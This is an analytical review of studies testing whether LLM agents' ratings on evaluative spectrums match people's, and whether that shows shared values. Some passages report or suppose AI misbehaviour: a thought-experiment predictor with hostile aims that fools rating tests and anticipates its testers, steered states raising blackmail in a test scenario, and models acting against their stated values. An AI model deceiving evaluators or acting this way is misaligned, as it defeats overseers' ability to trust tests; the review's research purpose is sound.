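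The agents' trait scores are another weak point because they come from questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found that differences between models on such questionnaires mostly reflect habits of answering. This may be less of a problem among agents that run on the same model. But the agent with the closest scores may still not have the most similar personality, which would make the measured advantage too small.

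### Most of the advantage came from bungee jumping

Li and colleagues also calculated the nearest agent's advantage for each cue. It was largest for "bungee jumping" (0.0757), "public speaking" (0.0751) and "surprise party" (0.0718). Of these, only bungee jumping belongs to the core set. An average advantage of 0.0163 over six cues totals about 0.098, so bungee jumping accounts for roughly three-quarters of the main result. The other five core cues average only about 0.004.

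On all three spectrums, one anchor describes excitement as unpleasant and the other as enjoyable. A personality questionnaire gives direct information about whether someone enjoys excitement, so an agent with an outgoing profile has good reason to choose "thrilling". This makes the result more believable, but it is evidence that similar people and agents agree about excitement, and only very weak evidence that they agree about beaches or weekend plans.

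The advantage also tended to be larger on cues where the agents differed more from one another (a correlation of 0.46 over the 22 cues). Some link is inevitable, because the nearest agent could not beat the average one if all 200 agents gave the same answer. The advantage had no clear relationship with how much people differed from one another.

The placements seem to reflect personality, at least in people. The six core cues explained 36 per cent of the variation in people's extraversion but only 12 per cent in the agents'. The agents' trait scores differed, but their choices reflected those differences less clearly.

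### What predicted a pair's score

Li and colleagues next tried to predict every pair's TUX from the differences between the person's and the agent's questionnaire scores. One overall distance across the eight traits explained 7 per cent of the variation. This rose to 11 per cent with eight separate differences, to 12 per cent with the decision styles added, and to 19 per cent with the person's average confidence added as well.

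They take this rise as a sign that TUX is more than noise. Adding predictors would produce some rise anyway, so their tests on people left out of the fitting are better evidence. In those tests, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.27 to 0.40, which supports their claim that the scores are partly predictable.

However, the regressions mostly predict how well a person matches agents in general, rather than how well they match a particular agent. The strongest predictor was confidence, with a coefficient of −0.29, so a person whose confidence is one standard deviation higher has a predicted score 0.29 standard deviations lower. A person's average confidence is the same whichever agent they face, so it can't help predict whether they match one agent better than another.

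The difference in extraversion was the strongest trait predictor (−0.18), but this seems to reflect the person's own extraversion more than similarity between person and agent. When Li and colleagues entered the person's and the agent's traits separately, the person's extraversion had a coefficient of 0.24 and the agent's −0.03, so extraverted people scored higher with agents of all kinds. Perhaps this is because the agents as a group answer much as extraverts do.

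The most direct test added the product of the person's and the agent's scores on each trait and decision style, which raised the explained variation only from 0.1804 to 0.1835. The term for extraversion was the largest (0.05) and had the expected sign, so there is slight agreement between people and agents with similar personalities.

Qwen2.5-7B had the highest explained variation of the four models (25 per cent) but the smallest advantage for the nearest agent. Explained variation would therefore have misled a researcher who wanted to know how well agents match individuals.

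The stars that mark significant coefficients are unreliable. In one regression, a coefficient of 0.0062 has a star for p < 0.05. With ordinary standard errors, an effect this small needs nearly 90,000 observations to reach that level, but 241 people and 200 agents make only 48,200 pairs, so the analysis apparently counted repeated attempts by the same agent as separate observations. One person's scores with the 200 agents are also far from independent, because they all depend on the same six placements.

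Some of the starred coefficients also contradict the hypothesis. For example, pairs that differed more in how spontaneously they made decisions agreed slightly more (0.07). The comparison between nearest and average agents is sounder because each person contributes only one difference.

### How Li and colleagues interpret the result

Li and colleagues call the effect modest and tacit understanding real but partial. They argue that current profiles are too shallow to capture the assumptions behind people's judgements. They accept that the regressions do not show that any trait causes agreement, that one kind of task is a narrow basis for conclusions, and that larger models or agents built in other ways might behave differently. In defence of the measure, they note that the advantage appeared in all four models, and also when they used every cue a person had placed (0.6699 against 0.6577).

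This evidence is enough to support a small link between similar traits and similar placements. It is weaker support for calling TUX a measure of understanding, because a score that depended only on how typical each person's answers are would also be predictable from traits and give similar regression results in several models.

The instructions still differed, since people predicted a similar peer's answer while agents gave their own. The instructions also told people that the researchers would compare their answers with another participant's, and that small differences mattered. Someone who takes this seriously may choose a safer, more moderate position, which would raise their distance score with most agents. This casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the nearest agent's advantage.

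Without scores for pairs of people or for the same models without a profile, we can't tell whether 0.667 is higher than two strangers would score, or whether the invented biographies improved the match.

### Agents built from real interviews

Other researchers have modelled agents on real people and compared each agent with the person it represents. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their life stories and their views on society. The interviews lasted about two hours each, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart.

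Park and colleagues divided an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency on the retest. The original result was 85 per cent for agents built from interviews and about 70 per cent for agents given only demographic facts (*Identity from the Outside*, 2026).

In the 2026 version of the study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and reported raw agreement rates. People repeated their own GSS answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Agents given the interview matched 69.4 per cent of the person's answers, and agents also given the person's answers to other survey questions matched 72.8 per cent. Agents given only demographic facts matched 60.4 per cent, hardly better than the 59.3 per cent achieved by choosing the most common answer to every question.

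This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can agree with a particular person beyond what typical answers would produce. Agents given the interview and survey covered two-thirds of the distance between how well the most common answer matched the person and how well the person's own retest did. Park and colleagues also compared the agents with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Agents given demographic facts matched the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the real person 61 per cent. With the interview and survey, they matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent.

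Some of this agreement is about facts rather than evaluations. For example, the GSS asks whether someone has a supervisor at work, and a model can work out the answer if the person mentions being a full-time student. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. The interviews still contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten.

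Two-hour interviews about people's lives improved the agents' predictions of people's survey answers, but not of how generous or trusting they would be with money. In five economic games with real payments, the average error was 0.27 of the scale when the agents had demographic facts and 0.29 when they had the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices on a retest differed by 0.21.

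### Digital twins

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. The most widely used public data for making digital twins come from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate on questions kept out of their profiles. The participants' own accuracy on a retest was 81.7 per cent, so the twins were about 88 per cent as accurate as the participants.

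In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article. Their accuracy score is one minus the average distance, as in TUX. They also included the comparisons that the TUX study lacks, calculating for each outcome how well the twins' answers correlated with people's answers across the participants.

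| What GPT-4.1 received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model achieved most of its accuracy without any information about the person. Adding the full profile raised accuracy by 0.014, close to the TUX advantage of 0.016, although the baselines differ. Accuracy with the full profile was not significantly higher than with 14 demographic facts. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model without a profile (0.175 away) than to those of the people they represented (0.252 away).

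The results look somewhat better when measured by correlation, which the full profile clearly improved. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with the full profile, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. TUX scores agents by distance alone, so it could hide this kind of improvement.

Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on outcomes that involved positive or negative evaluations, and on outcomes where some answers were more socially acceptable than others. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve performance overall.

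*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. In many of its tests, the models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether digital twins could replace some of a study's participants. In 12 reconstructed behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which people differ from the average. The researchers then tried a more favourable case, a study of political partisans in which party membership was directly relevant. Newer models and richer profiles helped in some ways but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants needed.

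### Agreement after removing the average answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated typical from person-specific agreement more thoroughly than anyone else. They compared the language model predictions released by four earlier projects with a simple baseline, which predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of other people's answers to it. The baseline was more accurate than the language model in all four data sets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

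This changes how the retest figures look. The table below combines the GSS results from Park and colleagues with Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the digital twin test, whose figures differ slightly from the original ones.

| Test and personal data | Same guess for everyone | Model | Person's own retest | Model as a share of retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, demographic facts | 59.3 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 76% |
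| GSS, interview | 59.3 | 69.4 | 79.5 | 87% |
| GSS, interview and survey | 59.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 92% |
| Digital twins, over 500 answers | 75.6 | 72.7 | 81.6 | 89% |

The interview agents scored ten points above the guess and the twins scored three points below it, although the twins look slightly better in the last column. The guess scores so high in the bottom row partly because that test gives credit for near misses, whereas the GSS score counts only exact matches. On the twins' test, predicting the same answer for everyone reaches 93 per cent of people's own retest accuracy. A percentage of retest accuracy is therefore evidence of person-specific agreement only if the researcher also reports what a guess would score.

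Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer from each person's answer and examined the difference. Suppose people place "bungee jumping" at 0.60 on average, and Ana places it at 0.90 now and 0.80 a month later. Ana's answers are 0.30 and 0.20 above the average. If Ana tends to place everything about 0.05 above average, the remaining 0.25 and 0.15 are specific to bungee jumping. The part that recurs is Ana's lasting response to it, and the rest is noise.

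They estimated the size of each part from 2,057 people's answers to 49 questions, many of which the same people answered twice, about four weeks apart. Lasting responses to particular questions made up 54.8 per cent of the variation around the average answers, people's general tendencies to answer high or low made up 6.4 per cent, and noise made up 38.8 per cent. A model could therefore predict much about an individual beyond the average answers. A person's own earlier answer captured 58 per cent of the lasting responses to particular questions, while the digital twin captured about 10 per cent.

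The twins' predictions contained some information specific to the person each twin represented. In the data from Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the predictions explained 4.44 per cent of the variation around the average answers. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions among people, the figure fell to at most 0.036 per cent.

On ten questions about support for policies, the twins captured lasting responses accounting for 13.4 per cent of the variation, compared with 0.4 per cent on 29 other questions, where people's lasting responses were about as strong. This difference between topics may explain why Park and colleagues had better results with the GSS, where the interviews and other survey answers often deal with related matters. A better model is a less likely explanation, because their 2024 agents reached 85 per cent of people's own consistency with an older model.

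Missing information in the profiles does not seem to be the only reason for the twin's errors. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the same records, and it explained 15.35 per cent of the variation around the average answers, compared with the twin's 5.28 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the statistical model also learned from other people's answers to the questions it was predicting. Still, the result shows that the records contain a good deal of information that the language model did not use.

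Further training on human answers did not solve the problem either. In the data from the 19 studies, it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the part of the variation that came from getting individuals' lasting responses right fell from 4.31 to 1.71 per cent. The trained twins differed from each other about as much as people do, but their differences mostly did not match those between the real people. Park and colleagues had more success when they trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would be tested on. It matched 75.2 per cent of new people's GSS answers, up from 69.0 per cent before training.

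### Value profiles

A twin's profile is a long record of answers, most of which are unrelated to the next question. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model read some of a person's earlier ratings and write a short description of the values that could explain them. For someone who rates offensive comments, the description might mention a high tolerance for profanity or a dislike of stereotypes. A second model then used only this description to predict the person's other ratings on the same kind of task.

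They measured success by how much a description reduced the second model's loss on the person's real answers. In a made-up example, the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with the person's earlier ratings and 0.93 with the value profile. The ratings lower the loss by 0.10 and the profile by 0.07, so the profile keeps 70 per cent of the useful information in the ratings.

The best profiles kept more than 70 per cent in all four larger data sets. One of these used named values, rights and duties instead of human raters, so only the other three are evidence about people. Demographic facts generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where they were more useful than the profiles.

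The 70 per cent figure describes how well the profile summarises the ratings, and it would be the same even if the ratings were nearly useless. Sorensen and colleagues do not compare the predictions with people's own consistency on a retest, so the result is not comparable to the 79.5 per cent for the GSS. The result does suggest that a few of someone's earlier judgements of the same kind predict their evaluations better than their age or income does. Sorensen's dissertation describes a later system that achieved the best results at the time in predicting individuals' subjective judgements.

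Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether people need individual profiles. They sorted raters into groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. For the political opinions and for a set of ratings of harmful chatbot conversations, eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as one profile per person. On these topics, a model that seems to agree with Ana in particular may only be predicting how people in her group, one of eight, tend to rate. Shared profiles predicted hate speech ratings much less well, because people's reasons for taking offence were more varied.

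## Whether shared ratings show shared values

A model can predict Ana's ratings without valuing anything that Ana values. Getting from matching placements to shared values takes four further premises about the model:

1. Its placements are stable.
2. They express its own evaluation, not a forecast of what people would answer.
3. That evaluation guides what it does.
4. The cues cover the things that matter.

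The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). But the premises are not independent. For example, evidence that a model's placements predict its conduct would also suggest that the placements are stable and amount to more than a forecast.

### Stability is the easiest premise to defend

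Kriegmair and Wulff found that models respond to particular words in repeatable ways, and models' choices between outcomes can also be very consistent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. For each model, they scored the outcomes so that a wider gap between two scores meant a more predictable choice. The scores predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

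But answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave four models a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire. In some versions they asked for a flower emoji after every word, put an unrelated dialogue before each item, or told the model that it disliked cats. The models' answers generally changed, though not at random.

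A respondent may also look decisive only because the question allows no other answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority. When the models could also call the two equal or answer "depends", they did so in 48 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. A spectrum has no such option, so a model that always puts "beach" at 0.5 may have a settled view of beaches, or it may have no view and use the midpoint to show that.

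People are inconsistent too, but that doesn't mean they have no values. If a model's placements stay the same across several wordings and both orders of the anchors, it is reasonable to call them stable.

### A perfect predictor with opposed aims

A hypothetical program can forecast exactly where any person will place any cue, but it wants people to be frightened, lonely and misinformed, which is the opposite of what most people want. When a researcher asks it to place "bungee jumping", it predicts that Ana would choose 0.80 and answers 0.80.

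The program's TUX with Ana is 1, and it also passes every stricter check. It matches Ana's ratings more closely than the average human answer does, because it reproduces the ways she differs from the average. When the researcher swaps the anchors, it answers 0.20, as Ana would. It also rates "bungee jumping without a rope" as she would. Its answers don't reveal its aims, and it can frighten Ana more effectively because it knows what she fears.

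Suppose that before the test a model is equally likely to share Ana's evaluations, to forecast them without sharing them, or to do neither. Suppose also that a close match has a 90 per cent chance in each of the first two cases and a 20 per cent chance in the last. After a close match, the probabilities are 0.9/2.0, 0.9/2.0 and 0.2/2.0, or 45, 45 and 10 per cent. The match is good evidence that the model has information about Ana's evaluations, but sharing and forecasting remain equally likely.

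The thought experiment is meant to show that even a perfect score could not establish whether a model shares people's values. No real model forecasts perfectly, and the thought experiment is not evidence that any real model wants people to be lonely.

The second premise fails by design for profile-conditioned agents. If the model follows its instructions, its placement is a prediction of what the described person would say. The same model can play a thrill-seeker and then a recluse, who would rate bungee jumping differently, so at most one of the two ratings can match the model's own view.

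An assistant without a profile is a harder case, and models' descriptions of themselves give some reason for doubt. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 model versions behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often each one abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. It then asked the models to predict their own behaviour across different conditions, such as different school subjects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions hardly correlated with their behaviour (0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But models did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's behaviour (0.35) than its own predictions did.

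So these models seem to have answered questions about themselves from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to spectrum tests, because predicting how often one does something is harder than stating an evaluation. A person who knows they hate parties might not know whether they give in more easily in arguments about chemistry or in arguments about law.

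Blandfort and Pawar's comparison would work well in a spectrum test, though. A researcher could ask a model where it places a cue, where most people would place it, and where a typical AI assistant would. If the first answers predict the model's later choices no better than the other two sets do, there is little reason to call the first answers the model's own evaluation.

### Replies to the thought experiment

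One reply is that the model has no incentive to predict a human rater's answers, because it never sees them and isn't rewarded for matching them. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that a model is deliberately passing a test. But a model trained to predict human text, and then to produce replies that people like, could still give the expected human answer because of that training, even when the task doesn't reward it.

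Examining a model's hidden states is a more promising way to test for shared values. Measurements of these states can show that the model represents good and bad, but a perfect predictor of human ratings would represent them too, because it needs to know what people like. To be evidence of shared values, a representation must also drive the model's own choices. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) lists several experiments of this kind. Pushing a model's hidden states in a direction associated with desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22 to 72 per cent. In another experiment, a direction associated with pain raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4 per cent to 25–75 per cent.

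These results are good evidence that some evaluative representations affect conduct. However, the pushes are artificial and might work by making the model write like a desperate character. The results also don't show that a placement on a spectrum comes from the same representations. Martorell and Bianchi found that models' ratings of their own wellbeing and focus tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.42), but the matching internal measurements were almost uncorrelated before the question (−0.05) and only weakly correlated after it (0.16). The ratings evidently contained something that the measured states did not, perhaps a habit of giving similar numbers to anything that sounds desirable.

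The remaining reply is that the predictor's conduct would reveal its values. A program that wants people to be lonely must at some point act on that aim, or the aim makes no difference. This seems right, but it means that the ratings were not enough. The researcher must also observe conduct that the program has not adjusted to suit the researcher. A perfect predictor of ratings could presumably also predict what its testers hope to see.

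### People can forecast too

A job applicant who places "working late" near "enjoyable" may be guessing what the employer wants to read. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that economists and other social scientists have long found gaps between what people say they prefer and what they choose, partly because statements reflect ideals and social pressure. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that had read people's statements of what they wanted with one that had seen their earlier choices. On average, seeing the choices helped the agent match people's later choices better. As few as two observed choices could be as useful as a statement.

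A person's placement is not proof of a value either, but the doubt is weaker because people usually answer from their own reaction. Ana can imagine standing on the bridge and notice whether the idea appeals to her. Working out what strangers would say takes more effort, and people often do it by starting from their own reaction. A model trained on human text is practised at predicting what people would say, so evidence is needed that it has a reaction of its own. Ana also avoids some things and pays for others, which is independent evidence that she has evaluations of some kind. A researcher who wants to give a model the same benefit of the doubt has to look for the same sort of evidence.

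### From ratings to choices

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) gives a simple example of the third premise. If an agent says it likes chocolate but does not choose it when offered several foods, its statement is only a report. A spectrum test collects only such reports. To test behaviour as well, a researcher could ask a model that places "planning a weekend trip" near "go with the flow" to plan one, then check whether the plan leaves any afternoon free.

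The paper also proposes a stricter test, in which the researcher edits one thing that an agent has stored about itself and checks whether only the related decisions change. For example, deleting an agent's memory of a bad fall should affect whether it books a bungee jump, but not how long it stays at parties.

Tagliabue and Dung found some of the best correspondence so far between what models say and what they choose. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then put each model in a virtual building with four rooms. One room contained letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In one condition, the model could roam freely. In another, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the favourite room and 2 for the room with criticism. In the third, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite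 room and 20 for the room with criticism. Each model had ten sessions per condition.

| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

The figures are the average numbers of letters read in the favourite room and in the room with criticism. With a free choice, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly preferred the topics they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 hardly distinguished between the rooms. When coins were introduced, both Sonnet models shifted towards the criticism, although the coins they earned had no stated use. The Sonnet models also got stuck in loops, and Opus 4 lost track of its money, so some of the changes may be due to confusion rather than weak preferences.

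In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026; not the digital-twin researchers) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by an estimated 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 per cent of the time (1/(1 + 10^(310/400))).

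The researchers also let models write about anything they liked and turned the results into questions. Nearly every model preferred answering these to any category of real questions from Quora. This looks like another match between what models write about freely and what they choose to answer, but models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have chosen the new ones, which models had written, for their writing rather than their topics.

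Ratings match choices much less reliably when the rating is general and the choice is specific. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model, once by its stated preferences in the abstract and again by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank values in the abstract, because this removed its weak preferences. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. A researcher could report any of these figures as the match between a model's stated values and its choices.

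*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of themselves with the advice they gave. It turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 everyday dilemmas and had 25 models advise on them. On a scale from 1 to 7, every model rated its tendency to recommend impulsive behaviour below 4. But in dilemmas where people were divided, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These two numbers can't be compared directly, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a particular percentage of cautious advice. Stronger evidence of a mismatch between ratings and advice is that the ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

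Other studies also report gaps between the values models state and how they act. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) used a set of 14,784 actions and found substantial gaps in six models, which varied by value, culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' dialogues departed from their stated values even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a model often took an action that it called harmful to real people when asked about it separately.

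Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they were capable of improving.

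This is strong evidence against treating a preference score as a motive for effort, but weaker evidence that the preferences have no effect, because a conscientious translator would also do the same job whichever charity benefited. When success would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work got worse and won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

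A mismatch between a model's stated preferences and its behaviour can also come from decision errors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to care more about others and the environment when asked about their preferences than when playing games. Because a player who cares about others can look selfish after misjudging the consequences of a move, the paper estimates preferences and decision errors together. This improved its predictions of the models' play.

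The third premise therefore holds for some kinds of conduct and fails for others. Models' choices have matched their statements most closely when both were about the same thing, such as topics of conversation, and nothing else pushed the model toward a different choice. Agreement about "a large party" on a spectrum test might predict which invitations a model would recommend accepting, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves under pressure.

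### What a model does with a word

Spectrums depend on evaluative words, and a model may use such a word differently from how people expect. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, studied this in two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They began by working out what each word does to a model's writing. For a word w, they computed

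e(w) = average of ∇ log p(o | x)

Here x is a plain prompt, such as a request for an article about cats, and o is what the model wrote when the prompt asked for, say, an enthusiastic article. The term p(o | x) is the probability that the model would write o in response to x. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the model's representation of the start of the prompt that raises this probability fastest. The average is over 100 prompts. Two words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction have similar effects on the model's writing.

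The researchers then asked people whether making a text fit one word in a pair better should also make it fit the other better. Three people judged each pair, and a pair counted as unexpected only if all three agreed. When the model unexpectedly treated two words alike, the researchers had it write with and without one of the words, and GPT-4 judged which text showed more of the unexpected quality.

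| Task | Model | Instruction | Unexpected effect | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing answers to ethical questions | Mistral 7B | "witty" | more "harassing" | 78% |
| Editing answers to ethical questions | Llama 3 8B | "humorous" | more "demeaning" | 100% |
| Writing articles, letters and reports | Llama 3 8B | "enthusiastic" | more "dishonest" | 97% |
| Writing articles, letters and reports | Llama 3 8B | "playful" | more "harmful" | 95% |

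For example, Llama 3 wrote an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope that reported its discovery of water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars and hinted at life there.

These are some of the most striking cases. In a sample of 30 unexpected pairs in the editing task, the effect appeared 85.6 per cent of the time for Llama 3. The baseline was 43.2 per cent, measured on pairs that people thought unexpected but that the researchers had not selected using the model's vectors. With a baseline this high, it matters that GPT-4 judged only which of two texts was more demeaning, so the text it chose might be barely demeaning.

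Jones and colleagues compared the models' writing with people's expectations but did not ask the same models to rate "witty" or "enthusiastic", so the study does not directly test whether a model acts on its own ratings. Some of the failures may also reflect a lack of skill, since many people also cause offence when they try to be witty about ethics. The study does show how agreement on a scale could mislead, because a person and a model might both place "an enthusiastic article" near "pleasant" and the person would still be surprised by the article the model wrote.

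### What the cues leave out

The six core cues in the TUX study include a party, a beach and a weekend trip, which may be the right things to ask about for an assistant that plans holidays. Small judgements can also reveal broader tendencies, and people's placements of those cues did reflect their extraversion. This is the strongest argument for the fourth premise, but it relies on patterns found in people, and the agents' placements reflected their extraversion scores much less clearly.

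Agreement in one area may not carry over fully to another. The models that Wang and colleagues tested ranked types of question similarly (a typical correlation of 0.79), but their rankings of types of work were less similar (0.5 to 0.6).

An average can also hide disagreement on the cues that matter most. Suppose a person and a model rate 98 everyday cues identically but choose opposite ends of the scale for "lying to a user for the user's own good" and "switching off a safety check to finish on time". Their distance score is 0.98. If those two cues carried half the total weight, it would be 0.50. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a value judgement.

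Another problem is that values often become visible only when they conflict, and longer lists of cues would not solve this. Suppose Ana rates honesty 0.95 and kindness 0.90 on a scale from unimportant to important, and a model rates them 0.90 and 0.95. The distance score is 0.95. Yet when a friend asks for an opinion of a bad novel, Ana will tell the truth and the model will not. To detect this difference, a researcher has to ask questions in which the two values conflict, as Mahajan and colleagues did with their dilemmas.

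### What agreement does for people working together

Matching ratings might predict how well people get on with a model, even if they are poor evidence of shared values. The closest evidence comes from pairs of people. Mahaphanit, Keller and colleagues adapted the game *Wavelength* to study why some interactions make people feel connected (*Learning to communicate a shared wavelength*, 2025). In each trial, the guesser received three clues to a target on a spectrum, such as bad to good or painful to pleasant, and chose a position after each clue. The clue-giver separately predicted those choices. Guessers felt more connected to clue-givers who predicted their choices accurately, and to those whose clues resembled the ones they would have given.

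The result supports the idea that a shared perspective helps people connect, but accurate prediction is also what the perfect predictor is good at. If the finding extends to models, a program with hostile aims could make people feel well understood. People who already feel connected may also judge a partner's clues more generously, so the link between connection and similar clues could run both ways.

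Feeling connected to a model is different from trusting it, and trust is useful only when it is warranted. In one dilemma from Taubenfeld and colleagues, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has checked neither their savings nor their work schedule. All ten people who considered the case preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once. A cautious user who had seen the model rate impulsive behaviour as unwise might have followed that advice because the model seemed to share their view.

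An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly showing some users that a model's placements match theirs, then giving all users a mix of good and bad advice. If users who see the match follow more of both the good and the bad advice, seeing it has made them more trusting without helping them judge when to trust.

### When people adapt to the model

Agreement may also grow because the person changes. In *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025), 20 English speakers in the United Kingdom played a word game with each other and with GPT-4o. Both players write a word at the same time, see each other's word, and try again until they write the same one. Successful games took 8.4 rounds on average with the model and 6.4 with another person. People playing with the model chose words that were less closely related to their partner's previous word. Whether they believed their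 partner was a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o moved towards its partner's words more than a person would, so people learned to keep to their own words and let the model do the adjusting. This is a change of strategy among a small number of players in a game, and it is nearly the opposite of people adopting a model's views. Still, it suggests that people adjust to a model's behaviour without needing to know that it is a model.

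Advice is more likely to change people's evaluations. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that, in dilemmas where people were evenly divided, a model's repeated replies favoured the same option more than 91 per cent of the time on average. Single replies from ten models of different families agreed at least 83 per cent of the time. If users follow such advice and come to approve of what they did, their views will drift in the same direction, whichever assistant they use.

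If people's ratings drifted towards a model's, the drift would appear as better alignment in a similarity score. Suppose a model rates "quitting a stable job for a start-up" 0.70, towards "excited", and Ana rates it 0.30. Their distance score is 0.60. If a year of the model's career advice moves Ana's rating to 0.60, the score rises to 0.90, although the model has learned nothing about Ana.

To measure this effect, researchers would need placements people made before they started using a model, and ideally a comparison group without access to one. Comparing Ana with a model she has never used is a weaker check, because models give such similar advice that one model's influence would also raise her agreement with the others. Norms from before chatbots became common offer a rough baseline for average opinion, though tastes also change for other reasons.
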